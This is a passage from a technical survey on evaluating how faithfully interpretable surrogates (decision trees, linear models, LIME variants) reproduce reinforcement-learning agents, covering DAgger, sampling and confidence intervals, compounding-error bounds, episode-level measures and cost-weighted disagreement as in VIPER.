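2. The tree plays some episodes. In every state it reaches, the investigator queries the agent for the action it would have taken, without carrying that action out.
3. She adds these labelled states to the earlier ones and fits a new tree to the whole pool.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and keeps the tree that does best on validation data.

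In the general version, the agent still makes some of the moves in step 2, each with probability $\beta_i$ in round $i$. This keeps a poor early tree from filling the pool with states that a better tree would never reach. The value of $\beta_i$ starts at 1 and may halve each round or drop straight to 0.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. A human expert's laps were all very similar, and training on more of them did not reduce how often the learner fell off the track. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 states each. In a *Super Mario* game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of how to get past an obstacle when already pressed against it. DAgger put the learner in those positions and recorded what the expert would do to get out.

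The pool therefore contains states in very different proportions from the agent's own play. In the gust example, 100 agent rollouts contain about 200 verge states among 20,000. If the straight-driving surrogate then plays 100 rollouts, it adds about 11,300 more verge states. They then make up 29% of the pool, although the agent spends only 1% of its time on the verge.

This helps the driving surrogate, which now has enough examples to learn the missing rule. But a tree with a limited number of leaves may use many of them on states that only a faulty tree reaches, and so describe the agent less accurately in the states it actually visits. The agent's labels in those faulty-tree states are still evidence of what it would do there, even if its training never prepared it for them. Zhang and colleagues use DAgger to fit the trees behind their explanations. Bastani and colleagues also collect states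 from the current tree's rollouts, then give more weight to those where an error has worse consequences. Agreement on the pool from either procedure is neither $F_B$ nor $F_W$, so measuring $F_B$ requires fresh rollouts with the agent in control.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to language-model agents and includes a variant in which the student starts an episode and the teacher finishes it. The same arrangement, with the surrogate as student and the agent as teacher, would make a useful test set for explanations. The agent is in control in every state after the handover, and those states show it recovering from the surrogate's mistakes.

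DAgger has to query the agent again in every round, which may be expensive or impossible. Niu and colleagues instead worked from a single recording. During training, they randomly replaced parts of the agents' recorded history with the surrogate's own output but kept the recorded actions as labels. Training without these replacements lowered the surrogate's balanced agreement on its own history by 5.9 points. The method changes only the history the surrogate receives, so it gives no information about what the agents would have done in market situations that never arose.

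### Errors in drawing the sample

Even after choosing $d_B$, the investigator has only a sample from it. Holding back a random share of the recorded states for testing is an easy mistake. Consecutive states in a rollout are nearly identical, so almost every test state then has a neighbour in the training data, one step before or after it. A large tree can score well by storing what the agent did in each stretch of each recording. Holding back whole episodes prevents this.

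Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of a team of five drones into trees with about 1,800 leaves each. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out states. Farooq and Iqbal describe these states as disjoint from the 100,000 training samples, but both sets could still have come from the same 1,000 episodes. The 97.9% may therefore overstate agreement on new episodes. The *Boxing* tree described earlier lost 16 points on fresh rollouts, though the cause may have been different.

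Splitting by episode fails if the episodes repeat each other. When the agent and environment are deterministic and the start state is fixed, every rollout is the same, so 100 rollouts contain no more information than one. Random start states reduce the problem but don't remove it, because two rollouts that reach the same state are identical from then on. The investigator can count how many test states also occur in the training data, exactly or after rounding, and report agreement on the others separately. The duplicates should still count toward $F_B$, because they reflect how often the agent visits each state.

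DAgger can also produce duplicates. In the *Mario* experiment, when the learner made all the moves after the first round, the early rounds contained many states with Mario stuck in the same place. Letting the expert make some of the moves gave more varied data, and Mario travelled slightly farther on average, 3,030 compared with 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long.

Rare situations may be missing from the recorded episodes. If a situation occurs in a share $q$ of episodes, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ independent episodes is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 1\%$ and $n = 100$ this is 37%, and it takes 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording the situation at least once. An investigator who already knows of the situation can start rollouts just before it and report the result as a selected-state score.

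The start states of the test episodes also need to resemble those in deployment. Farooq and Iqbal placed their drones uniformly at random on a grid, and they warn that their results do not cover clustered starts or starts near the boundary. This matters because 68% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred in crowded regions, where a drone had at least three others within communication range. If a fifth of the test states were crowded, the disagreement rate would be $0.68\times 2.1\%/0.2 = 7.1\%$ in crowded states and 0.8% elsewhere. If clustered starts then raised the crowded share to 60%, overall fidelity would fall from 97.9% to about 95.4%, with no change in either policy.

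### How much 20,000 states are worth

A sample that represents the agent's play well still gives an uncertain score, and counting states makes the uncertainty look too small. Suppose an investigator records 100 episodes of 200 steps and finds 97% agreement. If the 20,000 states were independent, the 95% interval would be

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.97\times 0.03}{20{,}000}} \approx \pm 0.24 \text{ percentage points}.$$

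But matches and mismatches cluster. An episode that takes the car into an unusual situation may contain a dozen mismatches, and many other episodes contain none. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the match indicators of two decisions in the same episode. With $m$ steps per episode and $n$ states in all, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, the 20,000 states provide about as much information as $20{,}000/20.9 \approx 957$ independent ones. The interval widens to $\pm 1.1$ points, more than four times the first figure. Another surrogate tested on separate episodes could score 96.5% and be equally good.

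Longer episodes hardly help, because as $m$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ for 100 episodes approaches a limit of $100/\rho$, which is 1,000 here. Drawing the same 20,000 states from more episodes helps a lot. For example, 20 randomly chosen steps from each of 1,000 episodes are equivalent to about 6,900 independent states and give an interval of $\pm 0.4$ points.

The investigator can use the cluster bootstrap to compute a 95% confidence interval without estimating $\rho$. She draws 100 episodes at random from her 100, with replacement, and recomputes the agreement over all their states. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This also works when episodes differ in length. To compare two surrogates, she should use the same resampled episodes for both and look at the difference in their scores.

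$F_W$ usually needs this correction more than $F_B$ does, because a surrogate may keep making errors after its first one. In the gust example, an episode's agreement under the surrogate's control depends entirely on when the first gust comes. With 100 episodes, the 95% interval around 43.3% is about $\pm 6.5$ points, compared with $\pm 0.7$ if each state is treated as an independent sample.

Sometimes even whole episodes are not independent. In Niu and colleagues' market, 200 agents trade on the same days, 20 on each of ten indices. They split the record by day, with 86 days for training, 6 for validation and 10 for testing. For the main intervals, they resampled 100 clusters, each containing one index on one test day. For one ratio score of 97.1%, this gave an interval from 95.8% to 98.4%. Resampling whole days gave 96.2% to 97.9%. They take this as a sign that dependence between indices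 on the same day is not a problem, but ten days are too few to establish this, since the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow with so few clusters.

### Surrogates fitted around one decision

To explain a single decision, such as one swerve, an investigator can fit a simple model only to states near the one where it was made, $x$. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure that most such methods share. The investigator generates neighbours of $x$, queries the black box at each, optionally gives closer neighbours more weight, and fits the simple model. Because she generates the neighbours, she also chooses the distribution of states on which the model's fidelity is measured.

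LIME, a widely used method of this kind, draws samples from the whole feature space and gives each sample $z$ the weight

$$w(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. When there are many features, hardly any samples fall near $x$. A weighted sample is worth about $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ equally weighted ones. With 13 independent, normally distributed features of standard deviation 1, $x$ at their mean and $\sigma = 0.5$, a sample of 5,000 is worth between six and seven, fewer than the 14 coefficients of a linear model.

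N-ball sampling avoids this waste by drawing neighbours directly from the desired region. It picks a random direction from $x$ and then a distance $r$ with density proportional to $K(r)\,r^{n-1}$, where $K$ is the weight at that distance and $n$ is now the number of features. The factor $r^{n-1}$ is needed because the outer shells of a ball have more volume than the inner ones.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compared LIME with two alternatives on classifiers for five medical, financial and chemical datasets. LEMON keeps LIME's linear surrogate but uses N-ball sampling. Their own method, HF-LIME, uses N-ball sampling and a surrogate made of joined straight pieces. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's and the classifier's predicted probabilities at 50,000 new points around $x$. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than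 LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. The width of the neighbourhood mattered at least as much as the method:

| Kernel width | Wine, neural network: LIME | Wine, neural network: HF-LIME | Liver, naive Bayes: LIME | Liver, naive Bayes: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.449 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.296 | 0.175 |
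| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| LIME's default | 0.499 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.203 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

On the wine data, the error grows with the width, as expected when a simple model has to fit a larger region. LIME's default width is $\tfrac34\sqrt{n}$, or 2.7 for the 13 wine features, which Shrestha and colleagues consider too wide to count as local. On the liver data, LIME's error peaks at a width of 0.3 and HF-LIME's at 0.5, and both errors are almost zero in the widest neighbourhoods. This is probably because nearly all the classifier's probabilities there are close to the same extreme, so a constant would fit them. The never-braking surrogate scored 95% for a similar reason. Reporting $R^2$ beside the RMSE would reveal this.

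LIME's error of 0.811 is also odd because a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, the test points at a width of 4 lie about four times as far out as the data, beyond where LIME took most of its samples. The other two methods learn from the same distribution as the test points, so part of their advantage at large widths probably comes from the choice of test. How to weight the test points is another choice, though it does not always matter. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.850 without locality weights and 0.847 with them, for a surrogate of a model that finds clinical features in images of the retina.

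The width of the neighbourhood can also reverse the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and fitted a linear surrogate around one of them. In the widest neighbourhood, the surrogate gave the first feature a positive coefficient, so a higher value favoured one class, but in smaller neighbourhoods the coefficient was negative. They then drew 500 new samples of 200 neighbours at each radius and refitted the surrogate to each sample. Agreement generally fell as the radius grew, and the sign change persisted. They recommend examining a range of radii instead of a single "right" one, and refitting on new neighbours at each radius to see how much the coefficients vary.

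Shrinking the neighbourhood makes high fidelity easier but leaves an explanation that applies to less. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of the region an explanation applies to its coverage, and prefer the larger region when fidelity and complexity are equal. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Let $A$ be the region for which an explanation is meant, $R$ its average error there and $\bar R$ its average error elsewhere. The error over the whole distribution is

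$$F_{\text{error}} = \Pr[A]\,R + (1-\Pr[A])\,\bar R.$$

If the region contains 5% of the distribution, with an error of 0.01 inside and 0.40 outside, the overall error is 0.38, even though the explanation may be excellent for the decision it was meant to explain. An overall error of 0.02 guarantees only that the error inside the region is at most $0.02/0.05 = 0.40$. A report of a local score should therefore include its coverage, preferably as the share of the agent's own states that fall in the region. A radius is harder to interpret because it depends on the units. In cart-pole, for example, the same difference in the pole's angle is 57 times as large in degrees as in radians.

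Many neighbours are also states that can never occur. For example, Atari agents commonly receive several successive frames at once, and moving the ball in only the last frame creates a jump that the game's physics rules out. The agent still returns an action, but its training did not shape that response, and a surrogate fitted to many such responses may describe the agent's real decisions less well. Shrestha and colleagues list variants of LIME that address this, including MPS-LIME, which accounts for dependencies between features, and CVAE-LIME, which trains a generative network to produce the neighbours.

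With a simulator, the investigator can instead return to a state a few steps before $x$, try different actions and use the resulting states, all of which can occur. But as in the recorded cart-pole states, features may seldom vary independently in these neighbours. If she wants to know which features the agent uses, she will then still have to query it on edited states.

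## Comparing whole episodes

An agreement score compares decisions one at a time, but in an episode each action also affects the next state. Suppose the surrogate of a driving agent copies every action up to a bend and then turns the wheel slightly too late. The car leaves the bend half a metre further from the centre of the road than the agent's car ever does, in a state unlike any in the surrogate's training data. If the surrogate is a decision tree, it still assigns this state to a leaf, but that leaf's action was learned from different states, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was. The second mistake takes the car even further from the states the agent visits.

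This is known as compounding error. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that it makes the bound on an imitator's loss grow with the square of the horizon. They studied learners that imitate an expert, but the argument also holds for a surrogate that imitates an agent, even if the agent performs poorly.

### The quadratic bound

Let $\varepsilon$ be the disagreement rate over the agent's own rollouts of $T$ decisions, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Assume for now that both policies are deterministic. Start them in the same state and give them the same random numbers, so that a gust which hits one car also hits the other for as long as the two are in the same situation. The bound then takes three steps:

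1. Until the first disagreement the two rollouts are identical, so the first disagreement happens in a state that the agent also reaches.
2. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the surrogate disagrees with the agent in the state the agent reaches at step $t$. The chance that the *first* disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, so
$$\Pr[\text{the two ever differ}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T\varepsilon.$$
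3. If the two never differ, their returns are equal. If they do differ, their returns are at most $T$ apart. Writing $J$ for a policy's average return,
$$|J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)| \le T\cdot T\varepsilon = \varepsilon T^2.$$

A disagreement at step $t$ can change only the rewards from step $t$ onward, so if the disagreement rate is the same at every step, the bound tightens to $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the earlier bound. For policies that choose at random, the argument still holds with the average total variation distance in place of $\varepsilon$, as long as the investigator links the two policies' random draws so that their actions differ as rarely as possible.

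For a surrogate with 98% agreement and episodes of 200 steps, the bounds are useless. The bound on the probability of any disagreement in an episode, $T\varepsilon$, is 4, but a probability can't exceed 1. If the errors were independent, only $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, of episodes would be free of disagreement. The bound on the return gap is 800 (402 in its sharper form), but no policy can earn more than 200. To guarantee a return within 10 points of the agent's with the quadratic bound, the disagreement rate must be at most $10/200^2$, or at least 99.975% agreement.

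In some environments the loss is this large. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every step in its lane, and a single wrong turn leaves it in a ditch for the rest of the episode. A surrogate that makes the wrong turn with probability 0.1% at each step loses 18.8 points on average over 200 steps, close to the sharper bound of 20.1.

### Clustered errors

A surrogate's errors are rarely independent. At 98% agreement, 100 episodes of 200 steps contain 400 disagreements. If they are scattered at random, nearly every episode has at least one. But suppose the surrogate disagrees with the agent only in tunnels, and ten of the episodes each include a tunnel that lasts 40 steps. All 400 disagreements then fall in those ten episodes, and the surrogate would drive exactly as the agent does in the other 90.

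It therefore makes sense to directly measure $\delta$, the share of episodes with at least one disagreement. For a given $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ can be as low as $\varepsilon$ or as high as $T\varepsilon$ (up to a maximum of 1). Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an imitator's average return falls short of the original's by at most $R\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible return. For deterministic policies, the coupling argument above limits the difference to $R\delta$ in either direction. In the tunnel example, this limit is $200\times 0.1 = 20$ points instead of 800.

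An investigator can compute $\delta$ from the agent's recordings by querying the surrogate in every recorded state, without letting it drive. Foster and colleagues also show that the result is the same whichever policy is in control, since the rollouts are identical until the first disagreement. Agreement on single decisions, however, can depend on which policy is in control. In the earlier example, where gusts push a car onto the verge and the surrogate fails to steer back, agreement was 99.0% with the agent driving and 43.3% with the surrogate driving, but 86.5% of episodes contained a disagreement whichever one drove.

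This symmetry needs care when the agent chooses actions at random. If the investigator draws the two policies' actions separately, even an exact copy of the agent will soon choose a different action, and $\delta$ will be close to 1 in a long episode.

### When the horizon matters less

The quadratic bound assumes that one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode. Often the agent could recover from it. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, $\mu$, as the most that a single departure from the agent's policy can cost if the agent makes all the later decisions. Let $\varepsilon_W$ be the disagreement rate on the states that the surrogate visits. Adding up the cost of each disagreement gives

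$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \le \mu\, T\varepsilon_W .$$

Suppose the car in the gust example earns 1 point per step in its lane. One extra step on the verge loses it about 1 point, so $\mu\approx 1$, and the bound is $200\times 0.567 = 113$ points. The actual gap is 111. The quadratic bound, computed on the agent's states, would be almost 400. In the ditch example, $\mu$ is close to 200 and the new bound is no improvement. It also limits only how far the surrogate can fall short of the agent, not how far it can outperform it.

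Foster and colleagues' main result is that the horizon can drop out altogether. Suppose an investigator has a fixed list of $N$ candidate surrogates, one of which is identical to the agent, and keeps a candidate that reproduces $n$ recorded rollouts without a single error. A candidate that errs in a share $\delta$ of episodes passes this test with probability $(1-\delta)^n$. With 95% confidence, the one she keeps therefore has

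$$\delta \le \frac{\ln(N/0.05)}{n}.$$

For a million candidates and 1,000 rollouts this is 1.7%, and the formula doesn't depend on episode length. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a standard training method that maximises the probability of the recorded actions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the imitator's loss, as a share of the possible return, did not grow when they lengthened the episodes.

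The assumption that one candidate matches the agent exactly is a serious obstacle for explanations. A readable tree usually cannot represent a deep network exactly, as with the diagonal border in the cart-pole example, and adding rollouts will not remove the resulting errors. Foster and colleagues give guarantees for imperfect candidates but leave a thorough study of that case to later work. The limit $R\delta$ does not depend on this assumption, so it still applies to a small tree, with $\delta$ measured on fresh rollouts. If a tree reproduces 300 independent rollouts with no error, $\delta$ is below 1% with 95% confidence.

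### Continuous actions can be worse than quadratic

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, exact matches are so rare that $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and all the bounds above are too loose to be useful. The investigator has to measure the size of the errors instead, which can grow much faster.

Let $x_t$ be the distance between the surrogate's car and the path the agent would have taken. As a rough model, suppose each step multiplies this distance by a factor $g$ and adds a new error $e$:

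$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + e .$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $g = 0.9$, the distance levels off at 0.01. With $g = 1.05$, it would reach 346 after 200 steps if nothing stopped the car first. The factor $g$ depends on both the environment and how the surrogate corrects a deviation. Recordings of an agent that rarely strays from its path are enough to make $e$ small, but they contain few corrections that could teach a surrogate to keep $g$ below 1.

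Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both with no intervention and with the expert in control. For some such problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recordings makes larger errors when in control than on the recorded states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. In a simulation of one such problem, the errors of an imitator trained to minimise squared error kept growing. Doing nothing or pushing at random gave larger errors at first but smaller ones by the end.

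The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic surrogates such as a linear formula for the steering angle, but not to a decision tree, whose output jumps at every threshold. A second result covers every kind of imitator. If the environment itself is unstable, as with a pole balanced on a cart, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation is safe if the expert keeps the system stable and its recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path. Their negative results concern learners that cannot ask the expert for more advice, so an investigator who can query the agent in new states, as DAgger does, is in a better position.

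### Measures for whole episodes

These bounds only limit what could go wrong, so the investigator measures the actual differences by running both policies from the same starting states, with the same random numbers where the simulator allows it, and comparing the rollouts.

The time to first disagreement, $\tau$, is the first step at which the surrogate would choose a different action from the agent. Plotting the share of episodes with no disagreement up to each step shows how long the surrogate can replace the agent without changing any action. In the gust example, half of the episodes have a disagreement by step 70. But $\tau$ doesn't distinguish a harmless disagreement between nearly tied actions from a fatal error, and it ignores everything after the first disagreement.

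The distance between paired trajectories covers the whole episode:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t-\hat s_t\rVert ,$$

where $s_t$ and $\hat s_t$ are the states that the agent and the surrogate reach at step $t$. It requires a common scale for quantities such as metres and degrees, and a rule for episodes of different lengths. It also punishes delay. A surrogate that takes the same route two seconds behind the agent may be far from it at every step. A useful baseline is the distance between two of the agent's own rollouts from the same start with different random numbers. If that is just as large, $D$ is no evidence against the surrogate.

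In many tasks people care mainly about the outcome, such as whether the lander touches down safely. The investigator can count the starts from which both policies have the same outcome. This is stricter than comparing success rates. If the agent and the surrogate each crash from 10 of 100 starts, their success rates are equal, but their outcomes match in 100% of cases if they crash from the same ten starts and in only 80% if they crash from ten different ones. Because successes are common, the share of matching outcomes needs a correction for chance, as agreement on actions does. It also doesn't measure how each policy reached its outcome.

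The return gap, $|J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)|$, compares average returns, and Bewley treats it as a separate objective from fidelity. Errors in opposite directions cancel in it: a surrogate that earns 50 points too many from half the starts and 50 too few from the others has a gap of zero. Dahlin and colleagues avoid this by comparing returns start by start. If $V(s_i)$ and $\hat V(s_i)$ are the two policies' returns from start $s_i$, their measure is

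$$\frac{1}{\max_s|\hat V(s)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(V(s_i)-\hat V(s_i)\right)^2}.$$

They applied it to the underpowered car that has to climb a hill, using 400 starts on a grid of positions and velocities. As they deepened ordinary decision trees from two levels to nine, agreement with the network on a finer grid rose steadily, but this error also rose slightly. They concluded that agreement better predicted a tree's average return. Grids like this probably include many states that a competent driver seldom reaches. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this as a reason for similar mismatches in cart-pole.

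The return ratio, $J(\hat\pi)/J(\pi)$, is popular because 100% looks like a natural target, but it only makes sense when returns are positive and well away from zero. The hill-climbing car, for example, loses a point at every step until it reaches the top, and Dahlin and colleagues' network averaged −154. A surrogate that never reached the top would score −200, giving it a ratio of 130% even though it performed worse than the network.

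Finally, the investigator can compare how often each policy takes each action in each state. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of the agent's decisions in which it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, $\hat d(s,a)$ the surrogate's share, and $m$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(d\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\hat d\,\|\,m).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In the gust example it is 0.37. Bewley points out that each such distribution belongs to only one policy, so a divergence of 0 means the two policies are the same, at least in the states they visit. However, a small tree will not reach 0, and above 0 a lower divergence does not guarantee higher agreement or a closer return. The divergence is also hard to estimate when states are continuous, because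 hardly any state occurs twice. The investigator has to group states into cells, and the result depends on the grouping.

### Higher return with lower agreement

Qian and colleagues measured both agreement and return for three kinds of surrogate. They trained agents with three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), recorded 1,000 rollouts of each agent, and fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to all the recorded states. One of their tasks was LunarLander, in which an agent receives eight measurements, such as height and speed, and at each step fires one of three engines or none. The surrogates earned these shares of their agent's return:

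| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

The tree matched the DQN agent's action in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that logistic regression clearly outperforms the tree for this agent. They treat return as the primary measure and fidelity as secondary.

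That is the right order for choosing a replacement, but 198.4% is a failure for an explanation. Suppose the agent averages 100 points. Someone who studied the logistic regression would expect a lander that averages 198 and would not know why the real one does so much worse. The surrogate has left out or corrected whatever holds the agent back. The tree also matches the agent poorly, but its return is 54 points from the agent's, compared with 98 for the logistic regression, so the tree is closer on both measures.

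Two of the Atari results are uninformative for a different reason. The A2C agent in *Ms. Pac-Man* took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and the one in *RoadRunner* did so in all 278,159. The fitted trees are single leaves, and every surrogate matches these agents perfectly. These perfect scores are no evidence that the method can explain an agent that chooses between actions, although "it always does the same thing" is a correct and useful explanation of a badly trained agent.

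An earlier method from two of the same researchers gives a more extreme contrast. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, which fits a simple model to states on the border between two actions. The researchers used one border state for each pair of actions, or 36 states for the nine actions in *Ms. Pac-Man* and 153 for the 18 in *RoadRunner*. A logistic regression fitted to the PPO agent in *Ms. Pac-Man* reached 82.9% agreement but played badly. A tree fitted to the DQN agent in *RoadRunner* matched only 54.7% of the agent's actions but earned more reward than the agent.

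Low agreement is expected with so few training states. A policy that differs from the agent in almost half of its decisions can still play well, presumably because *RoadRunner* allows many ways to get a good score.

### Equal return with different behaviour

An equal return is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, particularly when the task has a maximum score. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a seven-level pole-balancing tree and the network it imitates both earned the maximum return of 1,000 in every test episode, so the return gap is zero and the return ratio is 100%. The network learnt with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, and can apply any force between −3 and 3.

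The pole nevertheless swings under the tree's control because the tree chatters, switching rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, whereas the network applies small, smooth forces. The tree chatters because each of its leaves stores a single force. Suppose the pole is almost upright and the network applies a force close to zero, but the nearest leaves store −0.3 and 0.3. The tree pushes too hard, the pole crosses the vertical, and the other leaf pushes it back. On recorded states, this is an error of only 0.3 on a scale six units wide, so the tree's output follows the network's closely. On a real machine, the constant switching could wear out the motor.

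The size of the swing is uncertain. The study reports about ±0.5 radians, but also states that an episode fails beyond 0.209 radians. These figures can't both be right, because the tree never failed. The study's claim to have proved stability is too strong, because fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. The useful part of the study is its extra measures, the pole's largest angle and how often the force changes direction. Either one distinguishes two controllers with the same return.

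### Near-perfect agreement and a few crashes

The driving result that Bewley cites comes from *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020). The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of actions but crashed more often than medium-sized ones. Eleven simulated vehicles shared a track with junctions, and each chose one of five acceleration levels at every step. The trees had to learn to copy two hand-written controllers from recordings alone. One controller was itself a tree with 39 leaves, so a tree could copy it exactly. The other included a continuous feedback rule, and no tree matched more than about 97.5% of its actions.

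Bewley and colleagues grew a very large tree for each controller and pruned it in stages. They then let the trees drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and recorded how often the vehicles collided or came to a standstill. Trees of intermediate size appeared to fail less often than the largest ones. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that a tree with fewer leaves changes its acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly.

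The evidence for this ranking is thin. Up to a fairly heavy level of pruning, the trees averaged only one or two failures for the first controller and three or four for the second. If two equally safe trees had six failures between them, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur by chance 69% of the time. The result does show that the percentage of decisions a tree matches and the percentage of episodes it fails are poor guides to each other. The eleven vehicles make 11,000 decisions in a full episode, so a tree that matches 99.9% of them still disagrees with the controller about 11 times. That adds up to roughly 1,100 disagreements over 100 episodes, yet only a handful of those episodes failed, so nearly all of the disagreements must have been harmless.

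## Weighting disagreements by their cost

A disagreement rate counts a minor mismatch and a fatal one equally. Suppose an agent drives a car across a wide plain and then along a narrow cliff track, steering left or right at each step. An investigator records 1,000 states, 960 on the plain and 40 on the track. A wrong turn loses half a point on the plain, where the agent can correct it at the next step, and 100 points on the track, which is all the reward left in the episode. Surrogate P disagrees with the agent in 20 of the plain states, and surrogate C disagrees in 20 of the track states. Both have 98% agreement, but surrogate C mispredicts the agent in half of the states where a wrong turn is fatal.

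### The cost of one wrong action

Let $V_t(s)$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ at step $t$ onward, and $Q_t(s,a)$ its Q-value for action $a$ there. The loss of the surrogate's action is

$$\ell_t(s) = V_t(s) - Q_t(s,\hat\pi(s)).$$

This is what the agent would lose, on average, if the surrogate made one decision and the agent made all the later ones. For a deterministic agent, $V_t(s) = Q_t(s,\pi(s))$, so the loss is zero wherever the two policies agree. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over the surrogate's own episodes, equal the return gap exactly. The proof takes three steps:

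1. Let the surrogate play an episode, visiting states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and earning rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$. The Q-value of its action at step $t$ is the expected reward at that step plus the expected value of the next state. On average, then, $\ell_t(s_t)$ equals $V_t(s_t) - r_t - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$.
2. Add this up over all $T$ steps. Each step subtracts the value of the next state and the following step adds it back, so these terms cancel. Only $V_0(s_0)$, the rewards and $V_T(s_T)$ remain.
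3. $V_T(s_T)$ is zero because the episode is over. $V_0(s_0)$ averages to the agent's return and the rewards add up to the surrogate's, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t(s_t)\right] = J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi).$$

In the earlier example, gusts push a car onto the verge and the surrogate never steers back. Each disagreement there loses about 0.99 points, except at the last step, where it loses nothing. Over an episode these losses add up to 111 points, which is the actual gap.

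The same proof works with the two policies' roles swapped. Writing $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ for the surrogate's own values,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\hat Q_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))-\hat V_t(s_t)\right)\right].$$

This version suits an explanation better because it is computed over the states the agent visits. It also needs no Q-values from the agent, since the investigator can estimate $\hat Q$ by running the surrogate in a simulator.

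*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies a version of this identity to an agent rewritten as an ordered list of rules in the logic language Prolog. The task has two rooms, a key and a door, and its 16,944 reachable states are few enough to compute every value exactly. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the discounted form of the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound already permits the largest gap that any two policies could have when the disagreement rate is only 1%. The bound that weights disagreements by their cost was informative in all 15 training runs, and it was smaller than the discounted $\varepsilon T^2$ bound by a median factor of about 13,700.

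### How VIPER uses the cost

Bastani and colleagues used these costs to train better trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, collects and labels states in rounds as DAgger does, but adds a step before each new tree. The investigator gives every state in the pool the weight

$$w(s) = V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst action available there. She then draws a new training set from the pool, picking states with probability proportional to their weights, and fits an ordinary decision tree to it.

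The weight uses the worst action because the tree's action is unknown until the tree is built. The weight is therefore an upper limit on the loss. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10, even though a tree that picks the second action loses only 1.

States with a large weight are critical states, in which a wrong action loses much of the remaining return. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from *Pong*. A wrong move can lose the point when the ball is about to arrive, but it hardly matters when the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct it.

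The weighting let Bastani and colleagues use much smaller trees. To reach the maximum *Pong* score of 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while DAgger, which counts all errors equally, needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the sizes were 127 and 3,459. DAgger's trees are probably larger because most of their nodes copy choices that don't affect the score.

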